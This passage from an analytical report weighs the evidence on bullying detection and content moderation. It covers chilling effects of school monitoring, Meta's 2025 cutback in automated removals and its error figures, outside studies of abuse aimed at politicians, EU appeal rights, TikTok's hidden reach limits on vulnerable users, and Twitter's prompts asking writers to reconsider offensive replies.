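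In an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), some participants read terms reminding them that their online activities could be monitored, and then everyone saw an invented Facebook post about a political subject. Among those who read the reminder, people who thought their opinion was unpopular were less willing to express it. This fits Penney's conformity theory well, but the experiment again measured stated willingness, and nobody had to post anything under their own name.

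The most direct evidence about pupils comes from a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation. In the survey, 58% of pupils agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew their online activity was monitored, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for when they knew someone was monitoring them. These answers describe the pupils' own habits, so they are better evidence than predictions about a hypothetical law. They also match the complaint of the Lawrence plaintiffs, who said they had stopped saving drafts in their school accounts.

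However, the 58% who agreed with the statement can't be taken as the share of pupils whom monitoring has silenced, because the statement supplied the reason and agreeing with it takes less thought than recalling a particular message. Some pupils may have been withholding insults, and others probably said the same things on their own phones. Pupils who have only a school device can't switch as easily, so those who agreed may be keeping much more to themselves.

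Monitoring may harm pupils in distress the most. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring in K-12 Schools* warns that software looking for mental health problems could discourage pupils from discussing them or asking for support. It also predicts that pupils who already face more punishment, such as Black pupils and those with disabilities, will censor themselves more. For this it cites Sarah Brayne's 2014 research, which found that Americans who had been stopped by the police, arrested or imprisoned were less likely to deal with institutions that keep formal records, such as hospitals and banks. This finding is suggestive, but the study did not examine how people react to school monitoring software.

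### What people say about abuse

Surveys about harassment have the advantage of asking about things that have already happened. For *Online Harassment, Digital Abuse, and Cyberstalking in America* (2016), Amanda Lenhart and colleagues interviewed about 3,000 Americans aged 15 or over and found that 27% of internet users held back from posting something because they feared harassment. The share was 41% among women aged 15 to 29 and 33% among men of the same age. Many of these people may have kept quiet out of fear without ever having been harassed themselves.

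*Online Harassment 2017*, a Pew Research Center survey of 4,248 American adults, found that 27% had decided against posting something after seeing others harassed, and 13% had stopped using an online service for the same reason. This matters for bullying because a single attack in a class chat has many witnesses. If 24 classmates see a girl mocked for her opinion and a quarter of them then keep their own opinions to themselves, the attack has silenced six people besides her.

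In an Amnesty International poll of 4,000 women in eight countries, also from 2017, about three quarters of those who had experienced online abuse had changed how they used social media, and 32% had stopped posting opinions on certain issues. Citron and Penney argue that a central aim of such abuse is to silence its victims. When a detection system silences people, it does so by accident, whereas a bully who drives someone out of a group chat often intended to.

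Respondents to these surveys may misremember why they didn't post something years ago, and not every post they abandoned would have been worth making. Most were adults, and the figures date from 2016 and 2017. Platforms have changed their rules several times since then. The surveys support the claim that abuse silences many people, but they don't measure how many would post again if software removed more of it. Some might not, because people who have left a platform won't see that it has become less abusive.

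The CDT's 58% and Lenhart's 27% are not directly comparable, so they do not show that monitoring silences twice as many people as harassment. The CDT asked pupils about a system that watches them at school, while Lenhart asked a whole population about harassment, which many of them rarely face. The CDT's statement also refers to "true thoughts", which most people keep partly to themselves anyway. A fair comparison would ask the same pupils, in the same words, how often in the past month they had decided not to write something harmless because staff might see it, and how often because other pupils might attack them for it.

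### Rules on display in a science forum

J. Nathan Matias ran a more rigorous test, described in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation through Social Norms* (2019). He worked with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum that then had about 13 million subscribers. A program posted a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions, listing the forum's rules and saying that moderators enforced them. The other discussions had no notice.

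A reminder of rules and moderators might have put people off, as both theories of chilling effects would allow, or it might have reassured those who expected a hostile reception. In discussions with the notice, newcomers took part at a rate about 70% higher on average, and their comments were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules.

Discussions received the notice at random, so their subjects or the time of day are very unlikely to explain the difference. The study also counted comments people actually made. It is the clearest evidence in the research on this question that visible moderation can increase participation.

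However, the experiment changed only what people knew about enforcement, since moderators removed comments in both groups. Newcomers may also have joined because the notice told them what kind of comment was welcome, rather than because they felt safer. That information is useful to a first-time poster in a forum with strict rules against jokes and personal anecdotes. Unlike adults discussing science in a public forum, who can leave at any time, pupils cannot leave the school accounts they use for homework.

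### Facebook comments on either side of a threshold

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied the effects of automated deletion using data on 412 million Facebook comments. They relied on the fact that Facebook's system acts on a comment when its score passes a threshold. Comparing all deleted comments with the rest would not reveal these effects, because deleted comments are nastier to begin with and appear in angrier threads.

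Suppose a system deletes comments that score above 0.90 for abuse. Comments scoring 0.899 and 0.901 are almost equally abusive, and small accidents of wording decide which side of the threshold they fall on. If their threads then develop differently, the deletion is the most likely reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design because they look for a sudden jump in the results at the threshold.

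In practice the threshold does not settle every case. A moderator may delete a comment that scored just below it after a user complains, and some comments above it may survive. The design is then called "fuzzy", and researchers correct for it by dividing:

effect of a deletion = jump in later rule-breaking / jump in the chance of deletion

If crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70%, and later violations fall by 1 per 100 threads, then one deletion prevents 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 violations per 100 threads. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

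Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that deleting comments reduced later rule-breaking in threads with 20 or fewer comments, even by people whose own comments had not been deleted. They think the system stopped these conversations from escalating. Hiding comments instead had only small effects, which could have arisen by chance.

Violations could also have fallen because people stopped commenting, so the researchers counted all later comments. Users whose comments Facebook deleted did comment less for a while, but the fall in their rule-breaking lasted longer.

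That is reassuring, but the method measures the effect only for comments close to the threshold, where the system is most likely to be wrong. The published average may therefore combine abusive writers who calmed down with harmless writers who became more careful for no good reason, and it can't distinguish between the two groups. One of the three researchers also worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which was probably necessary to get the data but makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the work.

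The comparison also misses any chilling effect of the system as a whole, because the system's existence may make users on both sides of the threshold cautious. It does not measure whether people who had been afraid to comment joined in once the thread was calmer. Matias's experiment counted newcomers, but it did not vary the deletions.

### Who falls silent

No study has yet introduced bullying detection in some schools or chats and measured how much both the bullied and everyone else wrote afterwards. Existing research suggests that abuse keeps a substantial minority of people from posting, and that clear public rules can bring people into a discussion. Removing borderline abuse does not seem to drive most writers away. Surveillance probably makes some people avoid sensitive subjects, but the effect is probably smaller than Penney's Wikipedia figures suggest.

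The two strongest studies concern moderation of discussions that anyone could join, so they support software that removes abuse from public comments more than software that searches private files. Monitoring a pupil's diary creates an audience where there was none, whereas a person commenting on r/science already knows that others will read the comment.

The balance also depends on how many people monitoring and harassment each silence. Monitoring applies to every pupil, so deterring even a small share of them can cancel the benefit to those silenced by bullying. Suppose bullying has stopped 75 of a school's 1,000 pupils from posting, and detection leads a third of them to start again. That gain of 25 pupils would be cancelled if monitoring made just 2.5% of all pupils stop posting.

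However, counting how many pupils are silenced treats their losses as equal. A bullied girl may have left every group her classmates use, while a monitored boy may delete an occasional joke. If she has lost ten times as much as he has, monitoring could make 25% of the school hold back before it did more harm than good. The CDT's figure of 58% is above even that threshold, but the survey answer covers anything from withholding an insult to no longer writing about an illness.

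Harassment and monitoring can silence the same pupils. A gay teenager may stay quiet in the class chat because of homophobic classmates and avoid writing about being gay in a school document because an alert could out him to his parents. Speakers of African American English can be targets of abuse and also have their own jokes flagged more often. Detection may reduce the harassment that keeps these pupils quiet but also give them a new reason not to speak. A school-wide average would not show this.

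Both theories suggest ways to reduce the chilling effect while keeping detection. A school or platform can tell people exactly what the software looks for, what it ignores and who sees an alert, which removes some of the uncertainty that Penney thinks makes people conform. It can also respond to a first flag with a question instead of a punishment, which lowers the expected penalty in Schauer's account. Neither measure would help a pupil who doesn't want an adult to read her diary.

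## Meta's decision in 2025 to remove less

In January 2025 Meta announced that Facebook and Instagram had been taking down too many harmless posts and would now remove less. Platforms often adjust their removal thresholds but rarely announce it or publish estimates of their mistakes afterwards, so this change is the closest thing to a public test of the trade-off between over-removal and missed abuse. The results are hard to interpret because Meta changed several other things at about the same time.

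Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged in the announcement, which Tech Policy Press published as *Transcript*, that the change was "a trade-off" in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

### From filters to reports

Meta's software used to search for violations of every rule. After the change, it focused on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less severe violations, including bullying, Meta relied more on user reports before acting.

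Meta also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it tried to improve them, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It gave other classifiers additional signals. It also required more confidence before removing a post, by raising thresholds and sometimes adding layers of review.

Adding a layer of review before removal means Meta wrongly removes fewer harmless posts but misses more abusive ones. Suppose two checks each catch 90% of abusive posts and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If Meta removes a post only when both checks flag it, and their errors are independent, it removes 1% of harmless posts and 81% of abusive ones. In practice the errors will often be related, since slang that confuses one reviewer may well confuse the next, so the reduction in wrongful removals would be smaller.

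Meta made an exception for teenagers, and its software still hides bullying from them without waiting for a report. But a 14-year-old who gave an adult's date of birth when signing up would presumably lose this protection. Meta does not break its bullying figures down by age, so outsiders can't tell how well the exception works.

Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the US, loosened its rules on hateful conduct, especially about gender and sexual identity, and began recommending more political posts. EFF supported less automatic flagging and more staff for appeals in theory, but strongly opposed the new rules on hateful conduct. Meta began demanding better evidence before removing posts at the same time as it permitted more kinds of abuse, but a platform can do the first without the second.

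### What Meta reported about its mistakes

Meta justified the change with an estimate for December 2024, when it was removing millions of posts a day. It thought one or two in every ten of these removals might have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. The table shows that estimate alongside the figures Meta has published since.

| Period | What Meta reported | Where |
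|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% of removals possibly wrong | Not specified |
| January to March 2025 | Number of mistakes cut by half | US |
| April to June 2025 | Number of mistakes down by more than 75% "on a weekly basis" | US |
| July to September 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram | Worldwide |
| October to December 2025 | Rate of mistakes steady, apart from a bug | Worldwide |
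| End of June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Worldwide |

The US figures measure mistakes, while the worldwide figures measure precision, the share of removals that were correct, so the two cannot be combined into one trend. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first 50% cut. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) does not explain how it calculated the 75% figure either.

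The worldwide figures could reflect a large improvement in precision or almost none. If 10–20% of removals were wrong in December 2024, precision was between 80% and 90%, and by mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook. Most of the clear progress since Meta began publishing precision has been on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) implies that up to 13% of removals there were wrong, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share at about 8%. Precision on Facebook hardly changed between the two reports.

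According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period at the end of 2025.

Even at a precision of 90%, many people have their posts wrongly removed. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reported for the conservative site The Post Millennial that Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across the two platforms. Meta emphasized that these mistakes amounted to less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both descriptions are accurate, but the percentage is small mostly because the total includes an enormous number of posts that no system had any reason to remove.

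None of these figures is specific to bullying. Meta removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam from Facebook every quarter, and the company acknowledges that overall precision mainly reflects the areas with the most removals. If Meta removed 300 million pieces of spam, 92% of them correctly, and 5 million bullying posts, half of them wrongly, its overall precision would be 91.3%. That is only 0.7 percentage points lower than the precision for spam alone, so the published figure would barely reflect the errors in bullying removals.

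Meta also assesses the accuracy of its own removals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of removed posts as violating or not, a second person may check the label, and a third settles any disagreement. This should catch careless errors, but not a mistake that all three would make. If none of them knows that two friends use an insult affectionately, its removal counts as correct. The measure also does not yet cover every kind of removal, so part of any change in precision may come from wider coverage.

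### Fewer removals produce fewer mistakes

The number of wrongful removals depends on how much a platform removes as well as on how well it judges:

wrongful removals = all removals × (1 − precision)

If 15% of a platform's removals are wrong, cutting removals from 1,000,000 posts to 500,000 reduces wrongful removals from 150,000 to 75,000. The number halves even though each removed post is as likely as before to have been harmless.

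Social Media Today and SMEX, a digital rights organisation, both raised this objection to Meta's claims. Meta's own *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns that more removals at a stable precision will mean more mistakes, so fewer removals at the same precision must mean fewer mistakes.

Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* cites figures from Meta's own reports showing that proactive removals of harmful content fell by 51%, from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Meta's first report announced a cut in US mistakes of almost exactly the same size. The match proves little, because the periods differ and the removals were not limited to the US, but it shows that Meta could have halved its mistakes by removing half as much, without any improvement in judgement.

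The later claim that mistakes fell by 75% is harder to dismiss. If removals in the US had fallen by half over the same period, the share of removals that were wrong would have halved. Switching off the worst systems and raising thresholds ought to reduce that share. Meta could show whether it fell by publishing the number of US removals and their precision before and after the change, with bullying separate from spam.

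Someone whose harmless joke stays up benefits equally whether Meta judged it more accurately or never reviewed it, so the change should be judged by how much abuse stayed up for each harmless post spared. Meta made 17.8 million fewer proactive removals in those six months. If 10–20% of the forgone removals would have been wrong, as in December 2024, the change spared between 1.8 and 3.6 million harmless posts and left up between 14 and 16 million that broke the rules. Under the rule for setting thresholds, which weighs the harm of each kind of error, the change was worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is at least four to nine times as bad as a missed violation.

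This probably makes the trade look worse than it was. Meta says it switched off systems that were making too many mistakes, so the removals it stopped making should have been wrong more often than average. If half of them were wrong, the change spared one harmless post for every violation it left up. Some of the 17.8 million posts would also no longer have broken the rules on hateful conduct, and users could still report the rest. But Ynetnews says reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every additional report led to a removal, users made up for only about 3% of the drop in automated removals.

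### What the bullying figure leaves out

Meta's main measure of missed abuse is prevalence, which it estimates by labelling a sample of what users see. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. The midpoint rose by about 15%, but because the ranges meet at 0.07%, the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to a third. Meta attributed the increase to a spike in March, which it did not explain.

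The 15% rise in prevalence is small beside the 51% fall in proactive removals. Much of what the software used to remove may have been harmless or had few viewers, or the prevalence measure may miss much of the bullying. According to the bullying page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, prevalence counts only cases that labellers can recognise without a deeper understanding of context or meaning. It would count an obvious insult, but probably not a photograph in which three girls tag the friend they left out. It also would not show whether one person had sent another the same insult every day for a month.

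Prevalence is also a weak measure of bullying among classmates because it counts views. A cruel comment under a celebrity's photograph may get a million views, while one in a group of 25 pupils gets about 25. The second comment hardly affects prevalence, though it may do far more damage. If detection fell, many more children could see abuse while the published percentage barely changed.

SMEX argues instead that prevalence understates the increase because Meta's software now looks for fewer violations and so finds fewer. This seems mistaken, because Meta estimates prevalence by having people label a sample of posts, which can include ones the software missed. SMEX is right, however, that the rule changes make the hateful conduct figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Bullying is a separate category, so the loosened rules on hate affect its figures less.

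Meta's figures for bullying are also hard to compare over time. The reported prevalence on Facebook rose again in the third quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures that changed how samples were labelled. If reviewers now recognise bullying that they previously missed, the earlier percentages were too low, and the comparison between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 relies on less accurate labels. In March 2026 Meta said that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which changes the method again. Meta also reported in 2026 that prevalence had stayed about the same in most areas, but it was not comparing this with the period before the 2025 policy change.

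Proactive detection of bullying fell too. Social Media Today put the decline at about 20% over the first three quarters of 2025 and concluded that users were seeing more abuse. The decline alone doesn't show that, since users might have reported the same posts soon afterwards. It does mean that Meta relied more on reports from people who had already seen the post, including its target. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, asked the company to improve enforcement of its bullying rules in cases where targets must report the abuse themselves.

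### Eight million comments to members of Congress

The most prominent outside study is *Safety Off*, published in June 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. CCDH collected nearly 8 million comments on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the US House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers, covering the six months before and the six months after the change. It then used an AI system to find comments likely to break Meta's rules on violence, hateful conduct, or bullying and harassment.

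Bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 comments to 39,900. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) puts all abusive comments at 24,000 before the change and 78,000 after it. Ynetnews also reports that the total number of comments grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the last two columns of the table divide the abusive comments by those totals.

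| Comments | Before | After | Growth in number | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2,200,000 | 5,600,000 | 2.5 times | | |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 1.09% | 1.39% |

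The share of comments that were bullying did not change, so all of the increase in bullying can be explained by people writing two and a half times as many comments. The shares that were hateful conduct and violent threats, however, grew by about 70%. The study is therefore much weaker evidence on the part of Meta's change that concerns bullying than its headline figure suggests, but the growth in hate and threats still needs explaining.

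The count still matters because targets feel the number of bullying comments they receive, whatever the percentage. The average member in the sample received about 400 in the second six months, compared with 157 in the first. Meta may also have caused some of the additional comments by recommending political posts again. If so, the decision to promote politics increased the bullying, and restoring the old filters would be only one way to reduce it.

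The AI classifier is a smaller worry. Ynetnews reports that the researchers used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 and that manual checks found the results about 79% accurate. This probably means that about four in five flagged comments really broke the rules. It can hardly mean that the system classified 79% of all comments correctly, because it would then have made more than a million mistakes in the second period alone. If four in five flagged comments broke the rules in both periods, about 12,400 comments before and 31,500 after were real bullying, and the percentage increase is unchanged. The comparison would be biased only if the classifier made mistakes more often in one period, for example because it misread a new political nickname.

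The researchers also applied Meta's current rules to both periods, so the looser definition of hateful conduct can't have caused the increase in that category, though it might have done so in Meta's own figures.

Politics is harder to separate from the change in enforcement. The second period covers the first months of Donald Trump's new administration, when many people had reason to argue with their representatives. But the first period was also tense, with a presidential election and the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life in Pennsylvania. It would help to know whether threats jumped in January or rose gradually through the spring, and whether the same politicians also received more threats on a platform that had not changed its rules. The study shows that threats became more common after Meta's change, but without such a comparison it cannot show how many of them the old system would have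 removed.

An earlier study by ADL (2025), an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has the same difficulty. Its May 2025 press release reported a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic harassment of Jewish members of Congress on Facebook, but the number of comments these members received each day had also risen sharply. According to JNS's *Spike in Jew-hatred towards Jewish lawmakers due to new Meta policy*, Meta called the method flawed and said that all but one of the examples would also have been allowed before January. If so, the examples do not show the effect of the looser rules, though the system may previously have removed some such comments by mistake.

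In reply to CCDH, a Meta spokesman said that the company could not address the claims because it had not received the report before publication, and that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). This doesn't contradict the study, because abuse of 100 politicians can grow while the average for everything people see on Facebook stays the same. The spokesman's statement was also about hateful conduct, not bullying, for which Meta's own figure had gone up. WIRED had sent Meta a list of the abusive comments. The company did not discuss them, but many disappeared from Facebook hours before the report came out, according to *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*.

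The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is not a neutral observer. It had predicted that abuse would surge, and its open letter based on the results, *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse*, calls on Zuckerberg to restore proactive enforcement before the November 2026 elections. The letter reports that bullying doubled but omits the growth in comments.

The findings would not transfer easily to teenagers, because Meta lets people criticise public figures more harshly than private individuals and still automatically hides bullying from teenagers. Politicians also have staff who can read and report comments. Adults with no public role are probably the most exposed to the change, and neither study looked at them.

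### What a user can do about a wrongful removal

Users can usually appeal when Meta removes their posts, unless there are extreme safety concerns. Meta restores posts after successful appeals and sometimes after finding a mistake itself. Both appeals and restorations fell in the first quarter of 2025, but because Meta was removing less, both would be expected to fall even if the typical removal had not become more accurate.

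Users who lose an appeal can ask the Oversight Board to take their case. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but can decline its wider recommendations. Meta said it had committed to carrying out, or at least exploring, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. The Board chooses its cases and hears very few, so it is more useful for changing a rule than for restoring an ordinary user's post.

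The Board also hears from people who want a post removed. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 case in which the Board ordered Meta to take down an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman by manipulating her likeness. In a case about counter-speech (posts condemning harassment on a bus), the Board told Meta to widen its exceptions and give reviewers clearer guidance.

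People in the European Union have stronger rights under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online platforms handle content. A platform that removes a post must give the writer its reasons and disclose whether software detected the post or made the decision. The writer then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. These requirements cover posts that break the platform's own rules as well as illegal posts. In a written answer to the European Parliament, Virkkunen (2026), the Commission's executive vice-president, presents the explanations and appeals as the law's protection against over-removal.

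Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users challenge. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports that users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta alone in the second half of 2024, and that 35% of those challenges succeeded.

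A platform can have both a reversal rate of 30% and a precision of 90%. Suppose it removes 100 posts, ten of them wrongly. Six of the ten people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and so do 14 of the other 90. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it reverses six of 20 decisions, or 30%. Four harmless posts stay down because their writers never appealed. A high reversal rate can therefore mean that a platform makes many mistakes, or that people appeal more often when their posts were wrongly removed.

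A user who loses the complaint can go to court or to an outside dispute body approved under Article 21 of the law. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram and four other services. The body reviews removed posts, suspended accounts and potentially violating posts that a platform has left up. Platforms must cooperate with these bodies in good faith, but the bodies' decisions aren't binding. The bodies are also little used, and *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) puts the number of cases they reviewed at more than 1,800, compared with 165 million internal appeals.

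Targets of abuse seem to have less success with complaints. HateAid, a German organisation that supports them, reported illegal posts to several large platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and X. When platforms refused to act, HateAid's complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. After every available remedy, the platforms had removed just 57% of the posts. These figures come from *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the European Commission by Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament. They cover several companies, so the fall can't be attributed to Meta's change, and HateAid itself judged which posts were illegal. Still, a policy that relies on reports from targets works only if platforms take those reports seriously.

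The effect of Meta's decision also depends on how easily users can report content. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made users take unnecessary steps to report illegal content, and that their appeals did not let people explain their case or supply evidence. Without that chance, a user can't tell the reviewer that an insult was a joke between friends. A platform that breaks the Digital Services Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its global revenue, as RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) notes.

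An appeal can't recover the audience a post lost while it was down. A reply in an argument, for example, is of little use if it is restored three days later. Appeals also can't restore posts that people never wrote because they stopped posting after an earlier removal.

### Language models as moderators

Zuckerberg's trade-off applies to a given classifier. A better one can reduce both errors, and Meta hopes that language models will do this.

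Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation that caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also reports that a second system cut user reports of people impersonating celebrities and other public figures by 80%, and that a third stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Meta also credits language models with a fall in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

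Meta reports no such result for bullying. This may be only because it started with scams and sexual content, but those are also easier than bullying to judge from the post itself. Meta says the new systems account for more context, including slang, the meaning of emoji and the habits of small subcultures, and cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. That could help with reclaimed slurs and African American English, but less with private jokes.

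Meta promises to use a model only after it has consistently outperformed the existing system in tests. It says people will continue to write the rules, make the most complex decisions and have the final say on appeals over disabled accounts. It does not promise that a person will decide every appeal over the removal of an individual post, although the EU does not allow software alone to decide these appeals.

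Since Meta also plans to use AI to measure prevalence, similar models may both remove posts and help estimate how much abuse remains. If both miss the same kind of bullying, it will stay up and the published prevalence will not include it. Outside researchers could check for this by labelling a random sample of posts, including ones Meta left up, with help from people who know how the writers talk to each other.

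## Limiting reach and warning writers instead of removing posts

Meta's change was mostly about when to remove posts. Platforms can also use measures that sound milder than removal, such as leaving a post up but showing it to fewer people, or asking the writer to reconsider before posting. Limiting a post's reach can harm the writer nearly as much as removing it, especially if the platform keeps the limit secret.

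### The people TikTok kept out of view

In December 2019, the German news site Netzpolitik published Köver and Reuter's *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, which described TikTok's leaked moderation rules. One rule covered users "susceptible to harassment or cyberbullying based on their physical or mental condition", with facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. Moderators had to mark these users' videos as a risk, whatever the videos showed.

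TikTok showed videos marked "Risk 4" only in the country where the user had uploaded them. For someone in Germany, this cut the possible audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. TikTok set tighter limits for users it considered especially vulnerable. Their videos were tagged "Auto R" when they came up for review, after 6,000 to 10,000 views. The For You feed shows users suggested videos when they open the app. Once a tagged video passed a certain number of views, the system stopped recommending it there, so few people would come across it even though it stayed online.

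Human moderators decided who was vulnerable, and the system then applied the limits automatically. The moderators had about half a minute for each video, and a source at TikTok said the rules confused them. It is hard to see how anyone could recognise autism from a 15-second clip. Moderators also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos got the tighter limit by default. Some mentioned a disability in their profiles or hashtags, and others were fat. Many displayed a rainbow flag or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

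A TikTok spokeswoman said the company had chosen the rules "at the beginning" to counter bullying, had never meant them to last, and had realised that they were the wrong approach despite the good intention. The Guardian's *TikTok admits censoring certain users' videos to stop bullying* (2019) also reported the admission. TikTok said it had since brought in more nuanced rules, but the documents show that the old ones applied until at least September 2019. The source said managers in China had dismissed repeated objections from staff.

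TikTok had a reason to worry about large audiences. One of the 24 users was Annika, a 21-year-old kindergarten worker who posts videos of herself dancing. When two of her videos went viral, her followers rose from 800 to 10,000, and for two or three months strangers sent her hateful comments, including one telling her to kill herself. Similarly, Mosseri (2021) wrote in *Protecting Our Community from Abuse on Instagram* that much of the negativity towards public figures comes from people who don't follow them or have only just started to. Limiting a video's reach keeps many such strangers away before they can hurt anyone, while leaving the video up for friends. For a young company with poor tools for catching abusive comments, that may have seemed better than doing nothing.

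But limiting reach also keeps admirers away. Suppose that, of every 1,000 viewers, one leaves a cruel comment and 20 leave kind ones. Cutting a dancer's audience from 100,000 to 10,000 would prevent 90 cruel comments and 1,800 kind ones. Annika said her new followers saw her as a role model and that this had made her stronger. She thought TikTok's protection was unnecessary and discriminatory.

The rule also restricted the likely victims of bullying because of what other people might do to them. Constantin Grosch of the disability organisation AbilityWatch told Köver and Reuter that platforms should restrict abusive acts, not their victims, and that deliberately ignoring someone is itself a common form of bullying. More accurate judgements by moderators would not have helped, because restricting a harmless video did the same harm whether or not the user had Down syndrome. Users couldn't object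 because TikTok had not told them. Annika learned about the list from the reporters.

Instagram's Limits feature, which Mosseri announced in 2021, deals with the same danger more fairly. Users who expect trouble can turn it on to hide comments and message requests from people who don't follow them or only recently started to. The dancer keeps her audience and can turn the feature off herself. Nobody has to decide whether she is vulnerable, and the feature doesn't need a classifier, so TikTok could probably have built something similar in 2019.

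### Limits that nobody announces

Reducing a user's visibility without notice is called shadow banning. Platforms rarely confirm it, so users have to guess whether it has happened to them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey in which users most often diagnosed a shadow ban from a drop in likes and other engagement (44%) or by checking from a second account (42%). A drop in likes is weak evidence, since viewers may just have found the last video less interesting. Even Annika, who knew about the list, could not tell whether TikTok had stopped using it. She only had the impression that more people were seeing her videos.

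The same audit describes research on TikTok creators who believe the platform buries posts about marginalised identities and change what they post to avoid this. Hidden limits can therefore have a chilling effect even on people whose reach the platform has not reduced. This fits Penney's argument that people conform more when they are unsure of the rules.

Platforms also use hidden limits on posts that are offensive but don't clearly break a rule, and these at least fall on the person who wrote the post. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. In the first, the site hid offensive comments only after somebody had reported them, which cut views of such comments by just 12%. In the second, it scored posts and comments as soon as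 they appeared and hid those with a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.70, which cut views of offensive posts by 95%.

Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited the site, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts they wrote. There was therefore no measurable sign on Nextdoor that hiding abuse encourages frightened people to speak. One reason may be that there was little to hide. In the second trial's control group, only about one in 1,700 posts viewed counted as offensive, so most users would hardly have noticed the difference, though a girl whose classmates insult her every day might well notice it.

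Grüning and Katsaros think hiding changes nobody's behaviour because writers don't know it has happened. In the Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, deleting comments had a clear effect but hiding them did not, and only deletion came with a notice to the writer. The explanation is plausible, but the Nextdoor trials can't confirm it. In those trials, feeds were filtered for randomly chosen readers, so writers in both groups lost the same share of their audience. The results show that reducing how much offensive content people see doesn't reduce how much they write, but not how writers respond to losing readers without being told.

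### Twitter's request to reconsider

A warning before posting avoids the secrecy, because the writer is the first to know. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested one on Twitter, designed for people who write in anger and may regret it. When a writer pressed "Reply" and a classifier scored their English reply as probably offensive, Twitter showed them the text and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. Nobody saw more than two prompts a day.

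The experiment ran for six weeks from 26 February 2021 and included 219,052 users. When users wrote their first offensive reply, the researchers randomly assigned half to see prompts and half to see none. To assess the effect of the edits, they compared 100 revised replies with the original drafts. The estimates below apply those results to all the revisions.

| What the writer did | Out of 100 prompted replies |
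|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Deleted it | 9 |
| Made it less offensive | 8 |
| Edited it but left it equally offensive | 13 |
| Made it more offensive | 1 |

About 17 in 100 prompts therefore did some good. Many of the ineffective edits made no real change or put asterisks in a swear word.

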